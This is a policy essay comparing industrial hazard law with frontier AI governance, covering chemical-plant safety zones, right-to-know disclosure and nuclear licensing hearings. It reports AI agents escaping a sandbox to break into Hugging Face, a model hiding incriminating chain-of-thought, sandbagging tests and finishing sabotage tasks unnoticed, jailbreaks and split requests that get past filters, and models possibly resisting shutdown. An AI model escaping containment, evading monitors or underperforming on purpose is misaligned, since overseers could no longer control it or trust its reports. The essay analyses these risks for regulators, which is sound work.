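The oldest substitute is isolated testing, in which developers run a model's riskiest tests in a sandbox, a set of computers that is supposed to have no route to the outside world. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox by exploiting a software flaw before they broke into Hugging Face in July.

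A sandbox is more like a reactor's containment building than a buffer zone. While it holds, it protects everyone from what the model itself might do, but nothing outside it weakens the harm when it fails. Chlorine does less damage at one kilometre than at 200 metres, but the agents reached Hugging Face's servers with every ability they had inside the sandbox.

After the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could access the internet, then reviewed the work task by task to decide what could safely resume. It says meeting the stricter standards brought "great cost and delays". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also encrypted saved copies of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, and blocked internal use until the model had passed behavioural tests.

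Industrial regulators sometimes accept better engineering instead of more distance. HSE will reconsider its objection to a building near a pipeline if that stretch of pipe has a thicker wall. But an inspector can measure a pipe wall, while most of the public evidence that OpenAI's sandboxes now work comes from OpenAI.

Releasing a model in stages, first to a small group and later to the public, goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published its GPT-2 text generator in four sizes over nine months. The first stage is good at catching common faults but can miss rare ones. If the first users hold 100,000 conversations without serious harm, that shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate of serious harm is below about 1 in 33,000 conversations. At a rate just under that limit, 100 million public conversations a day would lead to about 3,000 cases of serious harm. Staging also does little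 to prevent a harm that needs only one user to act once after the last stage.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the most elaborate attempt to restrict access to dangerous functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to receive that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI put the ordinary version on general release two days later. It first limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, and then opened them to companies in Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work.

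The ordinary version of Astra relies on refusing harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, though OpenAI also runs separate filters. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once, so a lot depends on whether OpenAI notices the failed attempts.

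On 5 November OpenAI went further with a specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model went first to a few vetted customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attacks on a client's own systems, and that all approved customers in that tier should have it within weeks. By OpenAI's count, the model helped write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and every Android phone.

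Very few firms can use GPT-6 Cyber, while billions of people depend on software that it can break into. The vetted firms have good reason to get the flaws fixed, but someone who stole one of their passwords would not.

The last substitute, a cap on the scale of deployment, has worked for driverless cars. A car can only hit people near it, so having fewer cars on the road puts fewer people at risk. In August 2023, after a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, California's motor vehicle regulator made Cruise halve its fleet there, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night. The regulator suspended the company's permits that October, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along the road.

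The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set no cap on how many people or businesses may use a model. The EU counts business users, but only to help decide which models must meet its stricter duties. A cap would help most with correlated losses. If a model's fault cost every business that used it $1 million, a cap of 500 businesses would limit the direct loss to $500 million. A cap would do less for those businesses' customers. The CrowdStrike failure, for example, stranded passengers who had never bought anything from CrowdStrike.

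### Users, victims and the missing variable

Staged release, restricted access and caps all limit who can use a model. When the user is also the victim, these measures limit exposure to the harm. When the victim is a stranger, they only reduce the number of people who might do the harm, much as a locked gate keeps arsonists out of a fuel depot without moving the nearby houses farther away. They do nothing about a model that acts on its own. OpenAI names two routes to serious cyber harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and notes that the second exists during internal development too, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

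HSE's zones deal only with the risk that remains after the operator has taken every reasonable precaution. The AI measures are all precautions of the kind HSE assumes the operator has already taken, and nobody has an AI equivalent of the land kept empty around a hazardous site.

The obvious candidate for an AI equivalent of a safety distance is separation between computer networks. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Within hours it had crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and other multinationals, and the American government later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Maersk rebuilt its network with the help of one server in Ghana that had survived because a power cut had knocked it offline. Being thousands of kilometres from Ukraine did not protect the others. Networks do have internal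 barriers that slow an intruder down, but there is no reliable rule that harm halves with each extra step from the source, so planners have no basis for drawing a safety boundary.

The individual-risk calculation gives an odd result when the risk doesn't depend on distance. Suppose a pandemic started with an AI model's help were as likely as the chemical release above, once in 10,000 years, and would kill 0.1% of people everywhere. Each person's risk of dying from it would be 1 in 10 million a year, whether they lived in Enschede or Auckland. That is a tenth of the Dutch limit, so the hazard would be acceptable everywhere under that limit, even though it would kill about 8 million people when it happened.

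The societal-risk limit gives the opposite answer. Extended to 8 million deaths, the formula in the Danish report would allow such an event about once in 60 quadrillion years. No test could show that a model met this standard. The formula was meant for plants that might kill dozens or hundreds of people, so it may be unfair to extend it this far. But when the risk exceeds the limit, a chemical planner can move the houses another 400 metres and recalculate, while an AI regulator can only make the event less likely or the victims less vulnerable.

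### Signs that a limit is failing

Each substitute can stop working without any visible accident, so regulators would need to know what to look for.

| Limit | What it controls | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | What a model can reach | An outsider notices an escape before the developer does |
| Staged release | How many people use a new model | Serious faults first appear after the last stage |
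| Restricted access | Who can use dangerous functions | An unrestricted model can do the same things |
| Cap on scale | How many people depend on one model | Customers resell access, and nobody can count the final users |

The first sign appeared in July, with the Hugging Face intrusion.

There are hints of the third. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain about the limits on Daybreak Blue. They say the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models (models that anyone can download and alter) with the safeguards removed. The researchers want more access for themselves, so they aren't neutral, but a government laboratory could check their claim by giving both kinds of model the same tasks. CNA also reports that OpenAI is seeing groups try to distil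 its models, which means training a copy on the original's answers. OpenAI's list of approved customers doesn't control who can use a copy that somebody else owns.

OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, which the model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, so it may well be safer overall for now. But monitoring that becomes less reliable as models become more capable would still be a concern, as would a gas detector that became less sensitive as the tank got bigger.

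Attackers can also split up their requests, as some property developers split up their planning applications. Someone who wants help with a break-in can ask for it in a dozen harmless-looking pieces, across several conversations or accounts. OpenAI says its safeguards now handle context from multiple conversations better. A regulator could ask how often the company's reviewers find a harmful project only after putting the pieces together.

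### Where exposure can still be limited

HSE's table has columns for distance and rows for the people at risk, from factory workers to hospital patients. Distance has no equivalent for AI, but the categories of people carry over fairly well. A regulator can require stronger evidence of safety before a model is used in a school than before it is used in a warehouse. This works where the person at risk is the user, or where the harm has to pass through an organisation that can refuse to connect to the model.

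In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which spread through out-of-date Windows computers, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled about 19,000 appointments. A hospital can keep its ventilators and drug pumps off the open internet and practise working for a day without its software. Those steps protect patients from a fault in the hospital's own AI system and from an attacker using another one. A health regulator could also limit how many hospitals rely on the same model for the same urgent task, so that one bad update can't stop every emergency department in a region.

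Mandatory standards in North America already require the owners of important power grid control systems to put them inside an "electronic security perimeter", much like a fence, and to control every connection that crosses it. Regulators could require similar control over any AI agent that gives instructions to equipment inside the perimeter. This would leave far fewer routes in, though households that depend on the grid would still be exposed to whatever got through.

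Such rules should be in place before the hospital or the utility comes to depend on the model. An emergency department that has lost the staff who did a job by hand is in much the same position as Toulouse in 2001, where houses already stood near the factory.

Children's products are the clearest case, because the child is the user and an adult usually pays. In November 2025 Character.AI, whose customers talk to invented personalities, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, after parents sued over their children's suicides. OpenAI keeps teenagers on the service with tighter limits on what its models will say, and reports that Astra applies them more consistently than Sol did. Both approaches depend on knowing who is a child. A twelve-year-old using a parent's account is treated as an adult, whereas HSE can find the houses in its inner zone on a map.

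## Telling exposed people about the hazard

Planners can rarely clear the land around a plant once people live there, so industrial law also requires someone to tell those people about the hazard. At Bhopal, many people ran when the gas reached them, which made them breathe in more of it. Nobody had told them to lie down with a wet cloth over the face, which might have saved some of them because methyl isocyanate reacts with water.

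Information can also help people put pressure on a company. Shutting the windows gives little protection against what a factory releases all year round, but residents who know the amounts can take the figures to a newspaper or a councillor, or move away. Campaigners need figures they can compare with those of other plants, while an emergency leaflet has to be short and arrive before the accident.

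### What a plant's neighbours can find out

Bhopal moved many members of Congress to support the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). The act gives each state a commission, which appoints local emergency planning committees. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees the system nationally, and EPA (2020) describes the committees' main job as writing and maintaining the emergency plan for their area. Their members must include firefighters, hospital staff, journalists and people from the plants themselves. Plants have to supply:

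- notice that they hold more than a set amount of an extremely hazardous substance, so that the committee can plan for a leak;
- a yearly inventory of hazardous chemicals, with a copy for the local fire department;
- immediate notice of an accidental release, and a written report afterwards;
- a yearly form for each of more than 600 toxic chemicals, stating how much the plant released into the air, water and land.

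The yearly release forms make up the Toxics Release Inventory, a national database that anyone can search. To see most of the other files, a resident of Montgomery, Alabama, has to visit the local committee or the state commission during working hours, according to the City of Montgomery's *EPCRA Requirements*. It also lists a maximum fine of $59,107 a day for each violation. According to EPA's *What is EPCRA?*, a company may keep a chemical's exact identity secret in its inventories and yearly forms if it justifies the secrecy to the agency. This exemption doesn't cover notices of an accidental release, when a doctor may need to know what a patient has breathed in. Any citizen can sue a plant that fails to file its forms, whereas the state AI laws leave enforcement to officials.

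European law comes closer to what a neighbour needs in an emergency. *Items of information to the public*, an annex to the European Union's Seveso III, requires every site to give its operator's name and address, explain its activities "in simple terms" and name its dangerous substances. Each site must also explain how it will warn people and give the date of its last inspection. Upper-tier sites must add the main accident scenarios and the measures that control them. Anyone can request the safety report, minus its confidential parts, but the advice neighbours receive without asking is much shorter. A typical British leaflet tells people to go indoors, shut the windows, turn off the ventilation, listen to local radio and not fetch their children from school.

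Hazard information filed with the authorities helps only if someone uses it to plan. On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off its store of ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders. The company had told the state that it held up to 270 tons of the chemical, but the town's volunteer fire department had not prepared for an explosion there.

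### Worst-case scenarios and the 1999 law

A separate American programme, which Congress created in 1990, covers the worst accident a plant could have. The operator files a risk management plan with the EPA. For a toxic gas, the operator must assume that the largest single vessel empties in ten minutes in a light wind. It calculates how far the cloud would travel before most people could breathe it for an hour without serious harm, and counts the residents within that distance.

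The count greatly overstates how many people one release would reach, because a cloud drifts with the wind. If 600,000 people were spread evenly within a 10-mile radius, a cloud that spread out in a 30-degree wedge would reach about 50,000 of them, or one in twelve.

The EPA had planned to put these analyses on the internet when plants submitted them in June 1999. Environmental groups wanted a national list that ranked plants by the number of people inside the circle, to embarrass the worst into switching to safer chemicals. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could use the same list to choose which plant to attack. That August Congress exempted the analyses from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year and ordered a study of that danger. It also made plants summarise their worst cases for the neighbours, at public meetings or in some other way.

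The Justice Department concluded in 2000 that posting the analyses online would raise the risk of an attack. The government then set up reading rooms, where a visitor with identification can look at the analyses for up to ten plants a month, plus those for plants in the area where the visitor lives or works. Visitors may take notes but may not make photocopies.

This compromise kept most of the protective value, because a resident could still find out about the plant next door. But it made the data less useful for public pressure, because nobody could easily compare thousands of plants at ten a month. Critics of the law also argued that secrecy left the tanks just as dangerous. After the attacks of September 2001, the Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, D.C., replaced its rail tankers of chlorine with a form of liquid bleach within months, which removed the hazard for everyone in the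 circle, whether or not they knew about it.

### Whether disclosure changed anything

Researchers have studied the Toxics Release Inventory far more than the emergency files, mainly because it produces numbers. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined the inventory's first publication, in 1989, using an event study, which predicts how a share should have moved that day given the movement of the whole market and attributes the remainder to the news. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. That would be about 0.2% for a company worth $2 billion, less than many shares move on an ordinary afternoon, but the loss was statistically significant across the whole group. Journalists were also more likely to write about the companies with higher figures.

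The economists Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that companies whose shares had fallen furthest later cut their releases more than their competitors did. Later evidence on investors is more mixed. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that the market's reaction differed among three heavily polluting industries.

Neighbours reacted less than shareholders. In a 2003 study, Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer compared house prices across Massachusetts neighbourhoods when the first figures came out and as reported releases later fell. If buyers cared about the new information, prices should have dropped near the plants that turned out to be dirtiest and recovered as those plants cleaned up. Bui and Mayer found no significant effect of either kind. Buyers may already have known which streets smelled, or few of them may have seen the database. The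 number of pounds of a chemical released also doesn't show how dangerous it is to health.

Economists could test this again after 1998, when the EPA required several more polluting industries to report. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland note that these industries' data became public in 2000. Sanders studied the same change and concluded that the new figures did lead households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. People may respond to disclosure only when they learn something from it that they hadn't already guessed.

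Supporters of the inventory usually cite the fall in reported releases, which was about 40% between 1988 and 1999. There are several reasons to doubt that disclosure caused the whole decline, or that actual releases fell that much.

Plants that use less than a threshold amount of a chemical don't have to report their releases of it. A plant might use 11,000 pounds of a chemical, just above the 10,000-pound threshold for many uses, and release 1,000 pounds. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and releases 900, its actual pollution falls by 10% but its reported pollution falls by 100%. Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, estimated in 2008 that this effect might explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If that upper figure held nationally, a reported fall of 40% would be an actual fall of 24%.

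Companies also estimate many of the figures themselves. In 2006 Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that companies reported. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also suggested that plants had not measured carefully. Bui returned to the cause of the fall in a study of oil refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*. She used differences between states' rules on toxic chemicals and concluded that much of the fall may have been a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants.

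Publishing the inventory probably did some good, at little cost to the government. But the strongest evidence is for pressure from investors and journalists, who could compare companies using a standard figure for each chemical, site and year.

### What AI companies have to publish

California, New York and the EU require AI companies to publish a lot of information, but none of it resembles the leaflet about the siren. The table compares the AI documents with the two industrial ones.

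| Document | What a reader learns | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso leaflet | Likely accidents, the warning signal, what to do | Neighbours |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yearly releases of each chemical at each site | Residents, journalists, investors |
| Safety framework (California, and New York from 2027) | How the developer looks for catastrophic risks and what it promises to do about them | Employees, journalists and officials, who can compare promise and conduct |
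| Report on a new model (the same two laws) | Intended uses, restrictions, a summary of the risk assessment, the role of outside evaluators | Business customers, and to some extent ordinary users |
| Summaries under the EU code of practice | A shortened framework and model report, where publication would help to assess or reduce a severe risk | Researchers and customers |
| System card | Results of the developer's own tests, often in great detail | Researchers, security staff, large customers |
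| Anthropic's share prospectus | Anything that might reduce the value of the shares | Investors |

System cards, the technical reports that developers release with new models, are the most informative of these for a specialist. A hospital's security team can use one to estimate roughly how good attackers' tools may soon be, and a school can see how often a model misbehaves with teenagers. But system cards have no common unit like the pounds used to measure benzene. Each company chooses its own tests and sets its own danger levels, so OpenAI's "Critical" can't be compared directly with another developer's top rating.

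New York's registration statement gives names, addresses and owners, as the opening lines of a Seveso notice do, but a Seveso notice also describes accident scenarios and alarms. Someone in Manila who read every AI document in the table would learn that an AI model might help to start a pandemic, but not how anyone would warn her or what she should do. Part of the reason is that nobody has good advice to give, whereas people near a chlorine leak can be told to stay indoors for an hour because the cloud passes.

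Under the 1986 act, a plant with a serious leak must tell local officials at once. The July intrusion showed how far AI is from having a comparable warning system. A similar duty to warn Hugging Face would not have helped much, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The most widely reported hazard warning from an AI company in 2026 was the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, a document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It runs to 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The rocket company SpaceX's prospectus has 38 pages about risks out of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

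Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate. It also doubted whether insurers could cover the harm. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports more specific admissions: people may bypass the company's filters and monitoring, staff may switch these off by accident, and checks on customers vary with the channel they use to buy access. A regulator deciding where to look first would find the disclosure about customer checks more useful than the warning about risks to humanity.

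The warnings are written for investors. Anthropic says a safety failure could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", and so damage its business. It mentions the people the failure would harm mainly as a source of lawsuits and bad publicity. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Lawyers have good reason to advise this, since an investor who was warned will find it harder to claim later that the company misled her.

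Commentators disagreed about how frank Anthropic had been in its IPO filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* called it one of the wildest filings of the decade. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read it closely and found that it plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly, and treats controlling Anthropic's models as a mostly routine problem. Both can be right, because the filing is alarming for a prospectus but restrained for a company whose chief executive had warned a few weeks earlier that AI agents might take over the internet.

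A frontier developer's prospectus has more legal force than any safety framework. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the prospectus misstates an important fact or misleads by omitting one, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. California forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but only the state's attorney general can sue over them. An investor can decline to buy the shares, but a farmer in Kenya who faces the same pandemic risk has no shares to sell and no claim if the warning was incomplete.

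### Warning the people who can fix the flaw

For AI, the nearest equivalent to telling residents what to do when a siren sounds is advice to the people who maintain software. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The company said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that competitors would soon have models as good. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company withheld the model from general release and gave it to firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

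A warning about an open-source flaw usually goes through these steps:

1. The model reports a possible flaw.
2. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces it, checks that nobody has already fixed it and sends the maintainers a private report.
3. Anthropic posts a hash on a public ledger. This is a string of characters that a formula computes from the text of the finding. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, but when Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that the company had exactly that finding on the earlier date.
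4. Anthropic publishes the details about 45 days after a fix appears, or after 90 days if there is none.

This solves the problem that Congress struggled with in 1999. The people who can act on the warning get all of it, while everyone else gets proof that it exists, which doesn't help an attacker. The public can later check that Anthropic didn't invent its discoveries.

People who have been warned about a hazard can still struggle to fix it. By 22 May Anthropic had told software maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Part of the gap arose because most of the reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

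By November the gap looked much wider. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it competes with Anthropic for customers' attention. The larger number also includes every crash or suspicion that the model produced before anybody checked it (Anthropic, 2026), so it is not a count of real flaws. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the roughly 5,100 findings on the ledger that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and not since withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

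That is still low, and the ledger gained only 15 fixes between VulnCheck's September and November counts. At that pace, clearing the reported backlog would take more than fifty years. The ledger probably misses some fixes, though, since VulnCheck's own search found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Many of the reports may also be wrong. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool built into many kinds of devices, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received, rejecting 19 and rating six as minor.

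Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real, but the figure covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts duplicates as real. This may help explain why curl's results seem to contradict it. Many maintainers now receive unchecked reports, and they should expect a smaller share of those to be real. If half of a town's siren alarms were false, residents would soon ignore them, and volunteer maintainers with day jobs may start to ignore reports for the same reason.

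A fix also has to reach the machines that need it. The WannaCry attack hit English hospitals in 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, so each fix gives them a hint about the flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes Gartner analysts warning that the time between a fix and an attack has collapsed.

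Anthropic also chose whom to warn. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*, which notes that the company sells protection against the threat it is publicising. In August it began giving business customers the results of scans by its strongest model without letting them use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). A water company in a country with no partners still benefits when somebody fixes Linux, but it gets no help with its own pump software, which perhaps only a handful of utilities use.

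### Choices for a public that is everywhere

The simplest approach is to publish everything for everyone, which treats a reader in Lagos the same as one in San Francisco but also gives attackers any information that would help them. The contents list of an Anthropic report on the catastrophic risks of its models includes a section shown only as "[Appendix redacted]", between one on protection levels and one on guarding the model's weights. Readers can't tell whether the section was withheld because it would help a thief or because it would embarrass the company.

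California requires a developer to describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the full text for five years. The 1986 act has a stronger check. A company that claims a trade secret has to justify it to the EPA, and any member of the public can ask the agency to review the claim. Legislators writing AI laws could copy this without publishing dangerous details, as long as the agency employed people who could judge the claims. They could also copy the reading rooms, and admit researchers from countries where the developer has no office.

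Expert proxies are people who read the full documents on the public's behalf, as a local planning committee does with chemical inventories. For AI, these could include government testing institutes and non-profit evaluators such as METR. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Proxies can see what redaction hides and understand it better than most readers would. But the public doesn't get to choose them. A British institute answers to British ministers, and evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily may worry about whether it will admit them again.

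Public-interest auditors would have a legal right to enter and a duty to report what they found. Illinois comes closest with its yearly audit, although that will only check whether a company keeps its own promises. The findings will also appear months after the decisions they cover, so an audit can support pressure on a company but can't give timely warning of a hazard.

Warning defenders is the only option that doesn't depend on reaching billions of readers, because it protects people who never hear the warning. It works only if a defender can remove the weakness in time, as maintainers can for software. For an engineered virus, the best equivalents are the firms that make DNA to order, which can check orders for dangerous sequences, and vaccine makers, which took a record eleven months or so to bring the first Covid-19 vaccines to the public. Telling both about a model's new abilities before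 its release would cost little, and the dangerous details would go to a few hundred specialists.

Households need a different kind of advice, on how to cope with the effects of a disaster whatever its cause. In 2018 and again in 2024 the Swedish government sent every home a booklet on coping with war and other crises. It tells people to store water, food that needs no cooking, a battery radio and some cash, and to be suspicious of false information. This advice helps whether a storm, a foreign army or a runaway AI agent has cut off the electricity. Sweden could send the booklet to everyone because it has one government and about five million households. The advice would be little use to a family that can't afford to store a week's food.

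## Giving exposed people a say before approval

Industrial law gives some exposed people a chance to argue about a hazard before the authority decides whether to accept it, as well as leaflets and booklets to help them cope with it afterward. In most countries this means a consultation, in which people send comments that the authority must consider. American nuclear law goes further and lets an outsider become an intervenor, a party to the licensing case who can present evidence, obtain documents and appeal.

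### How an outsider enters a reactor case

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 obliges the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to grant a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected" who requests one. A case usually runs like this:

1. The NRC accepts a company's application for review and publishes a notice with a deadline for hearing requests.
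2. The outsider files a request that shows standing, a legal interest in the outcome, and makes at least one contention, a specific claim that the application falls short. The NRC's *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions* sets out both conditions.
3. A three-member licensing board, which combines legal and technical expertise, decides whether to admit the outsider and which contentions to hear.
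4. Both sides submit evidence on those contentions, mostly in writing, and the board rules.
5. The loser can appeal to the NRC's commissioners and then to a federal appeals court.

Since 1976 the NRC has used the courts' test for standing, which requires people to face an injury of their own, of a kind that the statute aims to prevent. According to the NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*, the agency presumes that anyone who lives or often spends time within 50 miles of a reactor has standing.

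In 2009, the applicants for a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, challenged this presumption, arguing that an accident was so unlikely that the neighbours' injury was only hypothetical. The commissioners replied that the presumption depends on whom a release would threaten, however unlikely the release. The licensing board added that the only estimate of the probability at that stage is the applicant's own, so the neighbours would have to accept the figure they wanted to dispute.

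Once admitted to the proceeding, an intervenor may raise any admissible point that could block the licence, even one unrelated to its own injury. The Calvert Cliffs intervenors pointed out that the French utility EDF owned the whole project, although the act bars foreign-owned companies from holding a reactor licence. The board agreed in 2012. The project had already lost its American partner, so the ruling may only have ended a project that was already failing.

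In US reactor licensing, the rules on contentions, the specific objections an intervenor wants heard, keep out far more people than the rules on standing do. In the early 1980s, intervenors could copy a contention from another reactor's case. At Shearon Harris in North Carolina, intervenors proposed 500 contentions, and the parties litigated about ten after two years of negotiation. Since 1989, intervenors have had to support each contention with facts or expert opinion and show a genuine dispute with the application.

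The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, a proposal from March 2026, reports that over 20 years, boards granted hearing requests in 60% of the cases where one was filed, but rejected most contentions. Of the eight combined licences (permission both to build and to run) that the NRC granted for large reactors, four went to an evidentiary hearing. These figures don't show how often outsiders won. At the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, citizens' groups got a hearing on one contention, about corrosion checks in a safety structure, and lost. In a recent case over a reactor planned on the Texas coast, a group had standing through its members and could pursue narrow parts of three contentions but not a fourth, according to an NRC account.

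Courts rarely help people who are refused a formal role in a licensing case, so the right to comment can be worth much less than the right to intervene. Several groups, including the Sierra Club and Beyond Nuclear, tried to contest a store for spent nuclear fuel in New Mexico. The licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected all their contentions, the commissioners agreed, and the groups sued (D.C. Circuit, 2024). The federal appeals court found that the NRC had acted reasonably, according to ELR's *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2024). In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a similar store in Texas, that someone who had only sent in comments was not a party and could not challenge the licence in court.

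### Shoreham

In the 1960s, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a reactor at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, which it expected to cost about $75 million. A local group contested the construction permit in long hearings and lost, and building began in 1973. Labour trouble, design changes and new safety rules then delayed the work. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require an emergency plan for everyone within about ten miles. Such a plan normally depends on the county's police and roads.

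In February 1983, with the plant nearly complete, Suffolk County decided that no evacuation could work. Long Island is narrow, and people east of the reactor would have had to drive towards it to get away. The county refused to take part in any plan, and Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. LILCO wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic.

The county and the state won important rulings against LILCO. In 1985 a licensing board ruled that the company had no legal authority to carry out its own plan, and in early 1988 another board found that an emergency exercise in 1986 had exposed fundamental flaws in it. But in 1987 the NRC had changed its rules so that it could license a plant without local cooperation, on the assumption that officials would do their best in a real accident. In early 1989 it expelled the county and the state from the case for withholding evidence,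 and in April it granted a full-power licence. By then LILCO, short of money and facing a hostile state government, had already agreed to give up the plant. The state took it over for $1 and dismantled it. The reactor had run only in tests, for the equivalent of about two days at full power, and customers paid for much of the roughly $5.5 billion cost through their electricity bills.

People often blame opponents for the whole cost, although LILCO had spent billions before the county refused. The stalemate was expensive too, since a $4 billion plant financed at 10% costs $400 million for each year it stands idle. The same objection would have cost very little in 1970, but the rules then did not require anyone to show that people within ten miles of the plant could evacuate.

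Most successes were smaller. In January 1984 a licensing board refused a licence to the almost finished Byron plant in Illinois after local intervenors challenged the quality of the contractors' work. The company had the work inspected again and got its licence later that year.

### What it costs and who pays

According to the NRC's history, reactors that entered licensing in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to reach commercial operation, while those that entered in 1968 took seven years and one month. In 1981 analysts predicted that the 1970 group would take more than twelve years. Officials thought hearings were one cause of the longer times, but the agency was also writing new safety rules throughout that period.

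The March proposal roughly estimates that an average contested case takes 4,150 hours of work for the NRC's staff, 3,925 for the applicant, 4,700 for the judges and their support, and 1,950 for the outside intervenor. The agency had no data on what applicants and intervenors spend. If the intervenor estimate is right, the work would take one person about a full working year and cost $585,000 at $300 an hour. Congress has long barred the NRC from paying any of it.

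Under a 1988 Ontario law, a panel could order anyone seeking approval for a big project to give advance funding to groups that represented a real public interest and lacked money of their own. When the province's power utility, Ontario Hydro, proposed a 25-year plan that included new reactors, the panel awarded the plan's critics more than C$20 million. The utility withdrew the plan in 1993, largely because demand for electricity had fallen. The law, which critics had called a subsidy for delay, lapsed in 1996.

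California's utility regulator lets a group that represents customers claim its reasonable costs after a decision if it made a "substantial contribution" to that decision and could not easily have afforded to take part otherwise. The utility pays and recovers the money from its customers. Paying afterwards discourages frivolous cases, but a group has to cover a year's wages before it knows whether it will be repaid. The system therefore favours established professionals, and one group, The Utility Reform Network, has received payments regularly for decades.

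### Faster hearings since 2025

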